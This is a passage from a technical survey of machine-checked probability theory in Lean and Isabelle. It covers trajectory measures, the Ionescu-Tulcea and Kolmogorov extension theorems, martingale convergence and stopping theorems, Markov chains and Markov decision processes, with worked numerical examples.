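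In Isabelle, Hölzl first constructed infinite products directly, in about 300 lines. Deriving them from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem reduced this to about 90 lines. In Rocq, Shinnar and Trager published a direct construction in 2022.

### An agent and its environment

Research on learning agents routinely uses trajectory measures. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) considers an algorithm that repeatedly chooses one of K options and receives a random reward. The algorithm is a sequence of kernels from past choices and rewards to the next choice. These kernels and the reward distributions together determine a unique probability measure on infinite sequences of choices and rewards. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) lets each observation depend on the whole history and obtains the joint law of actions and observations from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

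Let A be the set of actions and O the set of observations. At time n, the policy is a kernel πₙ from histories to A, and the environment is a kernel Eₙ from histories and actions to O. These are the inputs that the composition-product requires, so κₙ = πₙ ⊗ₖ Eₙ is a kernel from histories to A × O. Given a history h, the probability that the next action lies in B and the next observation lies in C is

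κₙ(h)(B × C) = ∫_B Eₙ(h, a)(C) dπₙ(h)(a).

If X₀ is the space of initial observations and every later Xₙ is A × O, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives one measure on infinite histories. Lean's dependent products are convenient here because X₀ differs from the other spaces.

Suppose that a delivery robot chooses between a main road and a shortcut every day. The main road is always safe, but the robot crashes on the shortcut with probability ½. After n days without a crash, it takes the shortcut with probability 2/(n + 2)², so it explores less as it gains experience. After a crash, it always takes the main road. On the first day, n is 0 and the composition-product gives these probabilities:

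| Action | Observation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Crash | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Shortcut | No crash | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Main road | No crash | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

After n days without a crash, the robot crashes on the next day with probability 1/(n + 2)². The probability of no crash in the first N days is therefore

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(N + 1)²) = (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)).

The probability that the robot doesn't crash is ¾ for one day and ⅔ for two. Each value is the probability of a cylinder, so it can be calculated with a finite number of composition-products. The event that the robot never crashes is the intersection of all these cylinders, and its probability under the trajectory measure is the limit of their probabilities, ½.

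Marion's theorem about restarting also applies. After 99 days without a crash, the conditional probability that the robot never crashes is 100/101, or about 0.99. One can calculate this by starting the process from the 99-day history and ignoring how likely that history was.

Uniqueness lets developers combine safety proofs. If one team bounds the probability of a crash and another bounds the probability of a late delivery, using the same kernels and initial distribution, both bounds concern the same measure. Their sum is therefore a bound on the probability that either failure occurs. If the world model is nondeterministic, each rule for choosing among the possible behaviours has its own environment kernel and trajectory measure.

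### The Kolmogorov extension theorem

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds a path one step at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous time, where there is no next moment. The Kolmogorov extension theorem instead starts from the joint law of the process at each finite set of times.

Let T be any set of times, and let Eₜ be the state space at time t. For each finite set J of times, let P_J be a finite measure on the product of the spaces Eₜ with t in J. The theorem has two conditions:

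1. *Consistency.* If H is a subset of J, then ignoring the times in J that are not in H turns P_J into P_H. A family with this property is *projective*.
2. *Regularity.* The topology of each Eₜ comes from a complete metric and has a countable dense subset, which makes Eₜ a Polish space. The events are those that the open sets generate.

There is then a unique measure on the product of all the Eₜ that agrees with every P_J.

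A model fails the consistency condition if the probability of a good Monday is 0.5 under the law of Monday alone but 0.6 under the joint law of Monday and Tuesday. Brownian motion satisfies the condition. Its joint law at times t₁, …, tₙ is Gaussian with mean 0, and the covariance between times tᵢ and tⱼ is the smaller of the two times. Removing a time deletes its row and column from the covariance matrix and leaves the other entries unchanged.

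The proof again assigns probabilities to cylinders and uses Carathéodory's theorem, but it needs topology to show countable additivity. Suppose cylinders A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … all have probability at least ε. By regularity, we can choose a smaller cylinder Cₙ inside each Aₙ, based on a compact set, so that the total probability lost is at most ε/2. Any finite number of the Cₙ have a common path, because their intersection has probability at least ε/2. By compactness, all of them have a common path, which also lies in every Aₙ.

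In the Lean version that Degenne and colleagues describe, as of 1 December 2025, the state space may vary with time. Textbooks almost never treat this case, and it required no change to the proof. The spaces are also slightly more general than Polish spaces, since two different points may be at distance 0 and distances may be infinite. Mathlib made this possible because it already had the necessary facts about compactness at that level of generality.

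Immler's 2012 Isabelle version allows any set of times but uses the same Polish space at each of them (Archive of Formal Proofs, *Theory Projective_Limit*). This is enough for Brownian motion, which takes real values at all times. A user with different Polish spaces could encode them in one larger space, but this would take extra bookkeeping.

### The two theorems compared

Mathlib's *Additive content built from a projective family of measures* presents the theorems as two ways to extend the same cylinder probabilities. The theorems differ in what the user has to supply.

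| | Ionescu-Tulcea | Kolmogorov |
|---|---|---|
| Times | 0, 1, 2, … | Any set |
| Input | A kernel from each history to the next state | A joint law for each finite set of times |
| Consistency | Automatic | The user must prove it |
| Topology | None | Polish spaces or similar |
| Result | A law of the path for each starting history | One law of the path |

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem requires no topological assumptions because kernels contain more information than joint laws. A kernel specifies the distribution of the next state after every history, including histories with probability 0. In standard Borel spaces, the disintegration theorem recovers these kernels from the joint laws, so for times 0, 1, 2, … Kolmogorov's theorem follows from Ionescu-Tulcea.

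The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is usually the better choice for a discrete-time model, since policies and environments are already kernels. Hölzl chose it over Immler's theorem, which is restricted to Polish spaces, because that restriction would have limited how users could combine Markov processes.

### Why the law cannot express continuity

The measure from Kolmogorov's theorem is defined on the product sigma-algebra, which the cylinders generate. Degenne and colleagues note that every event in this sigma-algebra depends on at most countably many times. This is because cylinders have this property, and complements and countable unions preserve it.

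The set of continuous paths is therefore not an event when the times are the real numbers from 0 to 1. If it were, whether a path is continuous would depend only on its values at the times in some countable set S. The path that is always 0 is continuous. Changing its value to 1 at one time outside S gives a path with the same values on S, which would also have to be continuous, but it has a jump.

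Two processes can even have the same law when one has continuous paths and the other does not. Let U be a random time chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. Let Xₜ be 0 at all times, so that every path of X is continuous, and let Yₜ be 1 if t = U and 0 otherwise, so that every path of Y jumps at U. At any finite number of fixed times, X and Y are almost surely equal, so they have the same joint laws. Those joint laws determine the law on paths, so X and Y have the same law there too.

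This matters when reading Lean statements because Mathlib gives every set a measure, even a set that is not an event, by taking the infimum of the measures of the events that contain it. Under the common law of X and Y, the set of continuous paths and the set of discontinuous paths both have measure 1. A theorem that the set of continuous paths has measure 1 would therefore be correct, but it would not show that a process with this law has continuous paths.

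Some safety properties, such as "the temperature never exceeds 100 degrees during the hour", depend on uncountably many times, so they are not events in the product sigma-algebra either. The usual solution is to replace the process with a continuous modification, if it has one. This is a process with continuous paths that equals the original almost surely at each fixed time. A continuous path that stays at or below 100 degrees at every rational time in the hour does so throughout the hour, so it is enough to check countably many times.

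## Which martingale theorems have been machine-checked?

Mathlib has contained the main martingale theorems for discrete time since January 2023 at the latest, and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs gained several of them between 2024 and June 2026. With these theorems, an equation or inequality about the next step is enough to prove facts about the whole path, such as whether it converges or how likely it is ever to exceed a given level. This is useful because most models have no simple formula like the product of daily probabilities that gave the delivery robot's chance of never crashing.

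### The definitions in Lean and Isabelle

In a game of double or nothing, a player starts with 1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. After n tosses the player's fortune Mₙ is 2ⁿ if every toss was heads, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and 0 otherwise.

A *filtration* is a family of sigma-algebras ℱᵢ, one for each time i, such that ℱᵢ ⊆ ℱⱼ whenever i ≤ j. In the game, ℱₙ contains the events determined by the first n tosses. Ying and Degenne define a filtration in Lean as a structure with three fields: the family, a proof that it is increasing, and a proof that each member lies inside the full sigma-algebra. The times can come from any preordered set. In Isabelle, Keskin uses a *locale*, a named set of fixed objects and assumptions that other locales can extend. The locale `filtered_measure` also fixes a first time t₀, so continuous time can be the real numbers from t₀ = 0 onwards,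 without a separate type of non-negative reals.

A process X is *adapted* if each Xᵢ is measurable with respect to ℱᵢ. In Lean this is `∀ i, strongly_measurable[ℱ i] (f i)`, in the syntax of Ying and Degenne's paper, and in Isabelle it is `X i ∈ borel_measurable (F i)` for every i ≥ t₀. In discrete time, X is *predictable* if X₀ is ℱ₀-measurable and each Xₙ₊₁ is ℱₙ-measurable, so Xₙ₊₁ is already known at time n. The player's stake is predictable because the player must choose it before the toss, while the player's fortune is adapted but not predictable.

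A *stopping time* is a random time τ such that the event τ ≤ i belongs to ℱᵢ for every i. The time of the first tail is a stopping time, but the time of the toss just before it is not, because identifying that toss requires knowing the result of the next one. The Lean definition is `∀ i, measurable_set[ℱ i] {ω | τ ω ≤ i}`. Isabelle's definition adds the requirement that τ ≥ t₀.

A *martingale* is an adapted, integrable process for which the conditional expectation of Xⱼ given ℱᵢ is almost surely Xᵢ whenever i ≤ j. In the game, the expected next fortune is ½ × 2Mₙ + ½ × 0 = Mₙ. For a *submartingale* the conditional expectation is at least Xᵢ, and for a *supermartingale* it is at most Xᵢ. In Isabelle, `martingale M F 0 X` makes this claim about a process X that starts at time 0. Ying and Degenne's Lean definition is

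`adapted ℱ f ∧ ∀ i j, i ≤ j → μ[f j | ℱ i] =ᵐ[μ] f i`.

This formula does not mention integrability, but it implies it because Mathlib defines the conditional expectation of a non-integrable function to be 0. If f j were not integrable, the case i = j would make it equal to 0 almost surely, and therefore integrable. This argument fails for inequalities. Without a separate integrability condition, any adapted non-negative process with infinite expectation at every time would count as a supermartingale, since the default value 0 is never greater than the present value. Mathlib therefore includes that condition in its definitions of supermartingales and submartingales.

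### The upcrossing inequality

A sequence of real numbers converges if it is bounded and, for all rational numbers a < b, it moves from below a to above b only finitely often. Doob's upcrossing inequality limits how often a submartingale can make this move.

Let σ₀ = 0. Let τₖ be the first time from σₖ onwards at which X ≤ a, and let σₖ₊₁ be the first time from τₖ onwards at which X ≥ b. Each trip from τₖ to σₖ₊₁ is an *upcrossing*, and U_N is the number of upcrossings that finish before time N. If X is a submartingale, then

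(b − a) · E[U_N] ≤ E[(X_N − a)⁺],

where x⁺ is the larger of x and 0. For double or nothing with a = 1, b = 4 and N = 3, the player completes an upcrossing by winning the first two tosses, so the left side is 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The right side is (8 − 1) × ⅛ = 0.875.

The proof that Ying and Degenne formalized compares two ways of betting on the process:

1. Replace X with Y = (X − a)⁺. This is also a submartingale, and it crosses from 0 to b − a exactly when X crosses from a to b.
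2. Bet one unit on every step of Y during an upcrossing. Each completed upcrossing earns at least b − a. An unfinished one cannot lose money, because Y was 0 when it began and is never negative. The total winnings are therefore at least (b − a) · U_N.
3. Bet one unit on all the other steps instead. The bets are non-negative and predictable, and Y tends to rise, so the expected winnings are at least 0.
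4. The two sets of bets together win Y_N − Y₀. The bets in step 2 can therefore win at most E[Y_N − Y₀] on average, which is at most E[Y_N].

The Lean proof of the seemingly obvious claim about crossings in step 1 took almost 100 lines because the times σₖ and τₖ are defined in terms of each other. Ying and Degenne avoided defining predictability by storing the bet on step k + 1 at time k, so the sequence of bets only has to be adapted. The Lean inequality omits the assumption a < b, which isn't needed because if a ≥ b, the left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0.

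### Almost-sure convergence

Suppose that X is a submartingale and E|Xₙ| ≤ R for every n. Under a probability measure, the right side of the upcrossing inequality is then at most R + |a| for every N, so the total number of upcrossings has finite expectation and is almost surely finite. Since there are countably many rational pairs a < b, this almost surely holds for all of them. By Fatou's lemma, |Xₙ| almost surely does not tend to infinity. So Xₙ converges almost surely to an integrable limit.

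The Lean theorem assumes a finite measure, a real-valued submartingale indexed by the natural numbers, and the bound R. In Lean, the supremum of an unbounded set of natural numbers defaults to 0, so a path with infinitely many upcrossings would have appeared to have none. Ying and Degenne therefore take the supremum in the non-negative reals extended with ∞. They credit an earlier proof of this convergence theorem to a 2022 Rocq project on stochastic approximation.

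Keskin (2024) proves the Isabelle version in *Doob's Upcrossing Inequality and Martingale Convergence Theorem*, mostly following the Lean proofs. This version assumes a bound only on E[Xₙ⁺], which is equivalent to assuming one on E|Xₙ|, because E|Xₙ| = 2E[Xₙ⁺] − E[Xₙ] and the expectation of a submartingale never decreases. Keskin also proves versions for martingales and supermartingales.

One of Keskin's examples is a gambler who bets on a coin that favours the casino and stops when the money runs out. If every bet is 1, the gambler's fortune is a non-negative supermartingale, so it converges almost surely. A sequence of whole numbers can converge only if it eventually stops changing, and the fortune changes at every toss until it reaches 0. The gambler is therefore almost surely ruined. The proof does not require calculating the probability of ruin by any particular toss.

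### Convergence in mean

In double or nothing, a tail almost surely appears, so the fortune Mₙ tends to 0 almost surely. But the average fortune is E[Mₙ] = 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 for every n, while the limit has mean 0. The expected distance to the limit, E|Mₙ − 0|, is also always 1, so the process does not converge in mean (in L¹).

This happens because the whole expectation comes from an event that becomes less and less likely while the fortune on it keeps growing. *Uniform integrability* excludes this. A sequence is uniformly integrable if the largest value over n of

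E[|Xₙ| · 1{|Xₙ| ≥ C}]

tends to 0 as C tends to infinity, where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For double or nothing, this expectation is 1 whenever 2ⁿ ≥ C, so the largest value never falls below 1.

Analysts define uniform integrability differently, requiring the integrals of |Xₙ| over events to be uniformly small when the events have small probability. This allows some sequences that the probabilists' definition excludes, such as the constants Xₙ = n on a space with only one outcome, where the only event with probability below ½ is empty. For finite measures, the probabilists' definition is equivalent to the analysts' definition plus a common bound on E|Xₙ|. Mathlib uses this combination to define the probabilists' version, so lemmas about the analysts' version apply directly.

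Ying and Degenne used this definition for the first machine-checked proof of Doob's L¹ convergence theorem. It has three parts, where ℱ∞ is the sigma-algebra that all the ℱₙ together generate:

- A uniformly integrable submartingale converges in L¹ to its almost-sure limit.
- If it is a martingale with limit X, then Xₙ is almost surely the conditional expectation of X given ℱₙ.
- If X is integrable and ℱ∞-measurable, its conditional expectations given ℱₙ converge to X, both almost surely and in L¹.

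For the third part, suppose someone draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and reveals its binary digits one at a time. After n digits, the number's conditional expectation is the midpoint of an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, so it converges to the number. Without its hypothesis, the second part would fail for double or nothing, because the limit is 0 and the conditional expectation of 0 is 0, not Mₙ.

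Keskin's 2024 entry omits the L¹ theorem because Isabelle did not yet have a theory of uniform integrability.

### Optional stopping

Let X be a submartingale, and let τ ≤ π be stopping times with π ≤ N for some fixed N. The optional stopping theorem gives E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_π]. Conversely, an adapted integrable process that satisfies this inequality for all such τ and π is a submartingale. For a martingale the two expectations are equal, so no rule for quitting a fair game by a fixed deadline changes the player's expected fortune.

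Without a deadline for stopping, the player's expected final fortune can differ from the starting fortune. In double or nothing, a player who quits at the first tail always leaves with 0, although the expected fortune at every fixed time is 1. The time of the first tail is almost surely finite, but no fixed N bounds it. If the player quits at the first tail or after ten tosses, whichever comes first, the expected fortune is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1.

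Mathlib contains both directions. The Isabelle proof is in Paulson's *The Fair Games Theorem* (2026). Claude 4.6 translated it from Mathlib, and Paulson then polished it by hand. In the proof, X_π − X_τ is the sum of the increments Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ over the times i with τ ≤ i < π. Whether i satisfies this condition is known at time i, so each term has a non-negative expectation. For the converse, take an event A in ℱᵢ. Let τ be i on A and i + 1 elsewhere, and let π always be i + 1. X_τ and X_π then differ only on A, so the inequality implies that the integral of Xᵢ over A is at most that of Xᵢ₊₁, which is the submartingale property for one step. Paulson also proves that a submartingale frozen at a stopping time is still a submartingale.

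### Maximal inequalities

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable with expectation 1 is at least 100 with probability at most 1/100. For a process, one usually wants to bound the probability that it ever reaches 100. Adding the bounds for each time gives a useless answer if there are many times.

Doob's maximal inequality avoids the sum. For a non-negative submartingale X, a level ε ≥ 0 and a time n,

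ε · P(max Xₖ ≥ ε) ≤ E[Xₙ · 1{max Xₖ ≥ ε}],

where both maxima are over k ≤ n. Mathlib has this theorem. For double or nothing with ε = 4 and any n ≥ 2, both sides equal 1.

Safety proofs more often use a supermartingale, such as a measure of danger that tends to fall. *Ville's inequality* covers this case. If L is a non-negative supermartingale and x > 0, then

P(Lₜ ≥ x for some t) ≤ E[L₀] / x.

The bound covers an infinite time horizon and, unlike the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, does not require bounded steps. Many supermartingale certificates rely mainly on it.

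In a copy of the documentation from December 2025, the summary of Mathlib's optional stopping file lists Doob's inequality for submartingales but not Ville's inequality. For a non-negative martingale X, Ville's inequality follows from Doob's, because the right side of Doob's is at most E[Xₙ] = E[X₀]. For a non-negative supermartingale L, it follows from the optional stopping theorem. Let σ be the first time up to n at which L ≥ x, or n if there is none. Since −L is a submartingale and 0 ≤ σ ≤ n, E[L_σ] ≤ E[L₀]. L_σ is never negative, and it is at least x if L reaches x by time n, so x times the probability of that event is at most E[L₀]. Letting n tend to infinity gives the result. Neither proof requires new theory, so if Mathlib lacks Ville's inequality, the gap is small.

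Ramdas's *Proof of Ville's inequality* obtains a sharper bound by also dividing by the expected overshoot, the average of L/x when L first reaches or exceeds x. For double or nothing with x = 3, Ville's bound is ⅓. The fortune jumps from 2 to 4, so the overshoot is 4/3 and the sharper bound is ¼, which is the exact probability of reaching 3 or more.

### Lévy's generalized Borel–Cantelli lemma

According to the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of independent events add up to infinity, then infinitely many of the events almost surely occur. The actions of a system that learns are not independent, because each depends on what happened before. Lévy's version therefore uses conditional probabilities. Let Sₙ be an event in ℱₙ for each n. For almost every outcome, infinitely many of the Sₙ occur if and only if

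P(S₁ | ℱ₀) + P(S₂ | ℱ₁) + P(S₃ | ℱ₂) + … = ∞.

The Lean theorem requires only a finite measure and that each Sₙ belongs to ℱₙ.

Suppose the delivery robot, after n days without a crash, takes the shortcut with probability 1/(n + 2) instead of 2/(n + 2)². Both are ½ on the first day. Let Sₙ be the event that the robot crashes on day n. On any path without a crash, the conditional probabilities of the Sₙ are now ½ × 1/(n + 2), and their sum is infinite. By Lévy's lemma, almost every path with an infinite sum contains infinitely many crashes, so the robot crashes almost surely, even though its daily risk still tends to 0. Under the original rule, it had an even chance of never crashing.

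The proof subtracts the sum of the conditional probabilities from the number of events so far. The result is a martingale whose steps are at most 1 in size. Almost surely, such a martingale converges if it is bounded above or below. But it would be bounded above and tend to −∞ if finitely many events occurred and the sum was infinite, and it would be bounded below and tend to +∞ if infinitely many occurred and the sum was finite, so both cases have probability 0. Ying and Degenne obtained the martingale from Doob's decomposition, which they also formalized. The decomposition splits an adapted integrable process into a martingale and a predictable part.

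This proof exposed a weakness in their definition of stopping times. Textbooks allow a stopping time to be infinite, for example when a process never reaches a given level. In the 2023 version of Mathlib, a stopping time had to have the same type as the filtration's times, so for the natural numbers it was always finite. Ying and Degenne had already given hitting times a deadline, which is the value returned if the process has not reached the level by then. Lévy's lemma has no natural deadline, so they defined an object that was almost a stopped process and reproved several lemmas for it. They suggested allowing ∞ as a value, but noted that users could then no longer use a stopping time directly as an index. Keskin's Isabelle definition also requires stopping times to have the same type as the filtration's times, but users can choose the natural numbers with ∞ as that type.

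### Keskin's criticisms of Mathlib

Keskin set out to reproduce Mathlib's basic theory of martingales in Isabelle and criticized two of its choices in 2023. One was that most of Mathlib's lemmas about martingales assumed a finite measure, although sigma-finiteness was enough. This makes no difference for probability measures, which are always finite. By December 2025, Mathlib's theorem that E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_π] for a submartingale required only a sigma-finite filtration, as Paulson's does. Keskin's 2024 convergence theorem assumes a finite measure, like the Lean original. One could extend the theorem to sigma-finite filtrations by applying it separately to countably many sets of finite measure in ℱ₀ that cover the space.

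The other, more important criticism is that Mathlib defined predictable processes only in discrete time. That definition refers to the previous step, which does not exist in continuous time. Keskin instead used the *predictable sigma-algebra*, which consists of sets of pairs (t, ω) of a time and an outcome. It is generated by the sets of all pairs with a time later than t and an outcome in A, for each time t and event A in ℱₜ, together with the sets of all pairs with the initial time t₀ and an outcome in A, for each event A in ℱ at t₀. A process is predictable if it is measurable with respect to this sigma-algebra. For example, if a trader checks at time t whether A has occurred and, if so, holds one share from just after t, the number of shares held is a predictable process.

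Lean's developers have since adopted this approach. By April 2026, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, the written plan for the Brownian motion package, contained the general definition, which stochastic integrals need, and a proof that it agrees with the one-step definition in discrete time. The November 2026 version of *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* takes the predictable sigma-algebra from that package.

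### Continuous time

In both libraries, the definitions of filtrations, adapted processes, stopping times and martingales cover continuous time, but the theorems above, from the upcrossing inequality to Lévy's lemma, are stated only for discrete time (0, 1, 2, …).

Some of these theorems would be false if time were indexed by the real numbers instead of the natural numbers. Let Yₜ be the process from the previous section that is 1 at a uniformly distributed random time U and 0 at all other times, and suppose that every ℱₜ is the full sigma-algebra. At each fixed time Yₜ is almost surely 0, so Y is a non-negative martingale with expectation 0. Ville's inequality with x = ½ would then imply that Y almost surely never reaches ½, but Y always equals 1 at time U. Textbooks exclude such cases by assuming that paths are right-continuous, so that the values at countably many times determine the rest.

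Ying and Degenne defined upcrossings for general time indices because they planned to approximate continuous-time martingales by discrete ones. The finance library has a first convergence result for continuous time, which covers right-continuous martingales with a common bound on E|Xₜ|ᵖ for some p > 1. It proves almost-sure convergence along integer times, but only convergence in probability along real times, where the textbook theorem also gives almost-sure convergence.

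## How much of the theory of Markov chains is formalized?

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends on its history only through its present state. In the weather model, for example, tomorrow's weather depends on today's but not on last week's. A single kernel describes every step, and together with a starting distribution it determines the trajectory measure. The theory concerns which states the chain reaches, how often it returns to them, and how its distribution behaves in the long run. Isabelle has had most of the elementary theory since about 2017. Lean has parts of it, mainly for finite chains and in packages outside Mathlib.

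### Stationary distributions and recurrence

In the weather chain, tomorrow is good with probability 0.8 if today is good and 0.4 if today is bad. If today is good with probability p, tomorrow is good with probability 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, which equals p only when p = 2/3. The distribution that gives good weather probability 2/3 and bad weather 1/3 is therefore *stationary*, meaning a step of the chain leaves it unchanged.

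From any other start, the chain approaches this distribution, and the error is multiplied by 0.4 each day. After a good day, the probabilities of good weather on the following days are 0.8, 0.72, 0.688 and so on. The factor is 0.4 because the chain behaves as if, each night, the weather stays the same with probability 0.4 and is otherwise redrawn from the stationary distribution. A good day then follows a good day with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 and follows a bad day with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, as in the original rules. After n nights, the starting weather affects the current weather only if there has been no redraw, which has probability 0.4ⁿ.

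A finite chain converges to a unique stationary distribution if it is *irreducible* and *aperiodic*. It is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other. A chain that never changes state is not irreducible, and every distribution is stationary for it. A chain is aperiodic if, for each state, the possible lengths of a return trip have no common divisor greater than 1. If good and bad days strictly alternated, every return trip would have even length. The stationary distribution would be ½ and ½, but the distribution of a chain that started on a good day would never approach it.

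Another question about infinite chains is whether their states are recurrent. A state is *recurrent* if a chain that starts there almost surely returns, and *positive recurrent* if the average return time is also finite. For good weather, the average return time is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2.5) = 1.5 days, the reciprocal of the stationary probability 2/3. A random walk on the integers that moves up or down with equal probability returns to 0 almost surely, but its average return time is infinite and it has no stationary distribution. If the walk moves up with probability 0.6, it returns to 0 with probability only 0.8.

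By the usual test, a state is recurrent exactly when the expected number of visits to it, starting from that state, is infinite. If the chain returns to the state with probability f < 1, each visit leads to another with probability f, so the expected number of visits is 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f), which is finite. For the upward-drifting walk, it is 5.

### The Isabelle library

Hölzl and Nipkow (2012), in *Interactive verification of Markov chains*, define a chain by a finite, non-empty set of states and a matrix τ of transition probabilities. For each starting state, they use an infinite product of probability spaces to construct a measure on infinite paths. The probability of any first n steps is the product of the n transition probabilities. Most of their proofs then use a one-step equation, in which the probability of an event from state s is the average, over the possible next states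 s′, of its probability from s′.

Many questions about a system concern reachability, such as the probability that it enters a set of goal states while staying within a permitted set until then. Hölzl and Nipkow prove that this probability is 0 exactly when the graph of possible transitions contains no such route. They also show that it is 1 if the chain cannot leave the permitted states before it reaches the goal and every state it can visit on the way has a route to the goal. A graph search can check this condition without arithmetic on probabilities.

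The proof uses *fairness*, which means that almost every path that visits a state infinitely often also takes each of that state's possible transitions infinitely often. In a finite chain, every infinite path visits some state infinitely often, so almost no path can miss an available route forever. The condition is not enough for an infinite chain. The upward-drifting walk always has a route back to 0, but from 1 it gets there only with probability 2/3. Hölzl and Nipkow also show that if a finite chain almost surely reaches the goal, the expected time to reach it is finite.

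Hölzl later extended this work, the *Markov Models* entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, to chains with countably many states. The entry's theory of state classification covers recurrence, positive recurrence and the visit-counting test. It also includes proofs that the stationary distribution of an irreducible chain is unique and that the chain converges to it if it is also aperiodic.

In *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Hölzl covers arbitrary state spaces and derives the *strong Markov property*, which lets us restart a chain at a stopping time in a proof. For example, after the first bad day, the weather behaves like a new chain that starts with a bad day. The day before the first bad day is not a stopping time, and restarting from that good day would wrongly give the next day a 0.2 probability of being bad, when it is certain to be bad.

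Work in the HOL systems started earlier, but its approach was less convenient. Hurd's 2002 thesis built probability on infinite sequences of coin tosses and analysed a simple random walk, as Hölzl and Nipkow recount. In 2011 Liu, Hasan and Tahar used that foundation to define when a process is a finite Markov chain. Their theory did not construct a path measure from transition probabilities, so a user had to supply a function from coin tosses to states and prove that it satisfied the definition, whereas a user of Isabelle needs to supply only the states and the transition matrix.

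### Verifying a network protocol

ZeroConf is a protocol that lets a device choose its own address on a local network. The device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends probes to ask whether another device is using it. If an answer arrives, the device picks again. If N + 1 probes in a row bring no answer, it keeps the address. A collision happens when the address was taken and every probe or its reply got lost.

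Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen address is taken, and p the probability that one exchange fails. All the probes fail with probability u = pᴺ⁺¹. Let e be the probability that the protocol ends in a collision. The device must first choose a taken address. Then either all the probes fail, or it starts again with the same probability e of ending badly, so

e = q(u + (1 − u)e), and therefore e = qu / (1 − q(1 − u)).

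Hölzl and Nipkow prove this formula in Isabelle for every number of probes, by induction. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM computes the answer automatically, but only for one system size at a time. They also prove that the expected running time is at most 0.007 seconds with 16 hosts, three probes, a 1% loss rate, 2 milliseconds per probe and a penalty of one hour for a collision. The analysis took a couple of days and about 260 lines.

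For the same parameters, the paper gives a collision probability below 10⁻¹³. But q is then about 0.000246 and u is 10⁻⁶, so the formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At least one of the printed values must differ from those in the Isabelle theorem. The probability is tiny either way, but the discrepancy shows that numbers in a paper can be wrong even when the theorem they come from is machine-checked.

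Hölzl and Nipkow's other case study is Crowds, which hides who is contacting a server by passing the request through randomly chosen members. Each member forwards the request to another member with probability p_f and otherwise sends it to the server. Suppose H of the J members are honest and the request passes through at least one dishonest member. Hölzl and Nipkow prove that the first dishonest member received it directly from its originator with probability 1 − p_f(H − 1)/J. With 90 honest members out of 100, p_f must be at least about 0.56 to keep this probability at or below one half. The proof took a couple of weeks and about 1,060 lines.

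### Continuous time

A continuous-time Markov chain can change state at any moment. Suppose good weather turns bad at a rate of 0.2 per day and bad weather turns good at a rate of 0.4 per day. The time until the next change has an exponential distribution, with a mean of 5 days in good weather and 2.5 in bad. The stationary probability of good weather is again 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4) = 2/3, but the error now shrinks continuously, in proportion to e⁻⁰·⁶ᵗ after t days.

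Hölzl (2017) constructs continuous-time Markov chains in Isabelle as jump-and-hold processes. At each step, the kernel gives a holding time from the exponential distribution for the current state, and then the next state. This is a discrete-time process whose values are pairs of a time and a state, so the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives it a trajectory measure. Adding up the holding times shows which state the chain occupies at any real time. Because the holding times are real numbers, Hölzl first needed a theory for uncountable state spaces.

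The Markov property is harder to prove here because t usually falls in the middle of a holding time. The exponential distribution solves this problem because it is memoryless, meaning that the remaining time has the same distribution as a new holding time, however much time has already passed. Hölzl completes the proof with a bisimulation argument, a method of showing that two processes have the same law by matching their steps.

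### Planning with a known model

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds choices to a chain. In each state an agent picks an action, which determines the distribution of the next state. A rule for picking actions is called a *policy* in planning and a *scheduler* in verification. Once the scheduler is fixed, the process has an ordinary trajectory measure.

Hölzl's MDPs represent an action by the distribution it leads to, so each state has a set of permitted distributions. His schedulers, which he calls configurations, may change over time (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021, *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*). The library defines the largest and smallest expectations over all schedulers. In a world model with nondeterministic human behaviour, a safety proof would have to bound the largest probability of harm.

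Planning usually aims to maximize a total reward in which a reward n steps away counts λⁿ times as much, for some discount factor λ < 1. The optimal value v(s) of each state then satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + λ · Σ K(s, a)(s′) · v(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, K gives the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over next states s′.

Suppose a machine works or breaks from day to day with the same probabilities as good and bad weather. It earns 1 on each working day, and λ is ½. On a broken day, the owner can pay 0.2 for a repair that raises the chance of a working day tomorrow from 0.4 to 0.8. If the owner never pays, the working state has value 1.75 and the broken state has value 0.5. *Policy iteration* computes these values and then looks for a better action. Paying on a broken day is worth −0.2 + ½(0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.55,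 which is more than 0.5, so the owner should pay. The new values are 1.76 and 0.56. Not paying on a broken day would now be worth 0.52, which is less than 0.56, so no change helps and the algorithm stops.

*Value iteration* approximates the values by starting from any guess and repeatedly putting the current values into the right side of the Bellman equation. If all the values start at 0, the first three estimates for a working machine are 1, 1.4 and 1.58. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most λ, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the estimates converge to the unique solution.

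Chevallier and Fleuriot derive the Bellman equation in Isabelle and prove that one policy is optimal from every starting state. They also prove that value iteration finds a policy within any chosen distance of optimal in finite time, and that policy iteration finds an optimal one. They use matrices instead of the Giry monad, and most researchers in reinforcement learning already know matrices. They make the type of states itself finite, because in Hölzl's version every theorem had to assume that a state belonged to the permitted set.

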